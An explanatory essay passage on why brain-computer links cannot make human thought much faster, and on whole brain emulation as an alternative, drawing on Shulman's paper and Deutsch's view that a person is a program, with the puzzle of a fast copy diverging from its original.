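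Connecting a fast computer to a person's brain would not by itself make the person think fast. The formula for research projects applies here too. If 1 per cent of the time a thought takes is spent on steps that must still pass through neurons, the thought can become at most 100 times as fast, however good the computer is. For a millionfold speed-up, the neurons' share would have to be less than a millionth. Extra storage has a similar limit, since a person who could search a vast library in an instant would still read the results at normal speed. Surgeons would also have to make the connection without damaging the brain, whereas a machine needs no such operation to become faster.

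Keeping pace would therefore require replacing nearly all of the brain's work, not just adding to it. One way would be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind as software. In a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carl Shulman cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates suggest that this might be feasible by mid-century. He argues that emulations could replace humans in almost any cognitive task, whether or not the emulations have mental states. That would make them serious competitors, but a person who hopes to become an emulation has a strong reason to care whether it would feel anything.

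Deutsch thinks that a person is a program, so on his view the same program on faster hardware is the same person. This is plausible if a scan replaces the original, or if engineers replace the brain a little at a time. But if the scan left the original unharmed, a fast copy with her memories would exist alongside her, while her own neurons still fired about 100 times a second. She could reasonably say that the copy had kept pace with the machines but she had not. After one year, the copy would have lived through a million years that she knows nothing about, and might have less in common with her than her neighbours do.
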